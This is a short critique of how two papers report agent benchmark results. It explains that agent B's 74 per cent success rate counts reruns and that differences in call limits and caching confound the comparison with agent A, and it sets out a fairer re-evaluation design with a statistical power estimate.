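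Paper 2's claim that B solves 74.0 per cent of the tasks needs rewording because the figure includes reruns. According to the traces, B passed 352 tasks on the first attempt and ended 30 runs without an answer. Rerunning those 30 produced 18 more passes. A user who gets one attempt should therefore expect a success rate of 70.4 per cent.

The reported scores do not show that B is better than A. Without the reruns, B's lead shrinks from 4.0 points to 0.4. A was also allowed only a third as many calls as B, and it reached its limit and failed in 40 runs, or 8 per cent. With B's limit of 30 calls, A might score anywhere from 70 to 78 per cent.

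Only 305 of B's first attempts passed within ten calls, so B would score 61.0 per cent at Paper 1's limit, compared with 70.0 per cent for A. This is only weak evidence that A is better, because A used live websites and B used a cache. Broken pages may have lowered A's score, or responses missing from the cache may have lowered B's, and no calculation from the saved runs can correct for these effects.

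An evaluator could settle most of this by rerunning model A on all 500 tasks, with Paper 2's cache, a limit of 30 calls and no second attempts, then comparing the results with B's first attempts task by task. Because neither agent knows its limit, the evaluator can also find both agents' scores at any limit from 1 to 30 by cutting the same runs off at that many calls. Running B under Paper 1's settings would be less useful, because the websites have since changed and runs limited to ten calls can't show what either agent does with thirty.

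If the two agents disagree on about 13 per cent of the tasks, a single run of each has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of about 4.5 points. Detecting a smaller gap would take more runs of both. The evaluator should also compare the cache hit rates, because B's pilot runs may have filled the cache. If A has more misses and still wins, the result is still valid, but if it loses, the evaluator has to check how many of its failures followed a miss before concluding that B is the better model.
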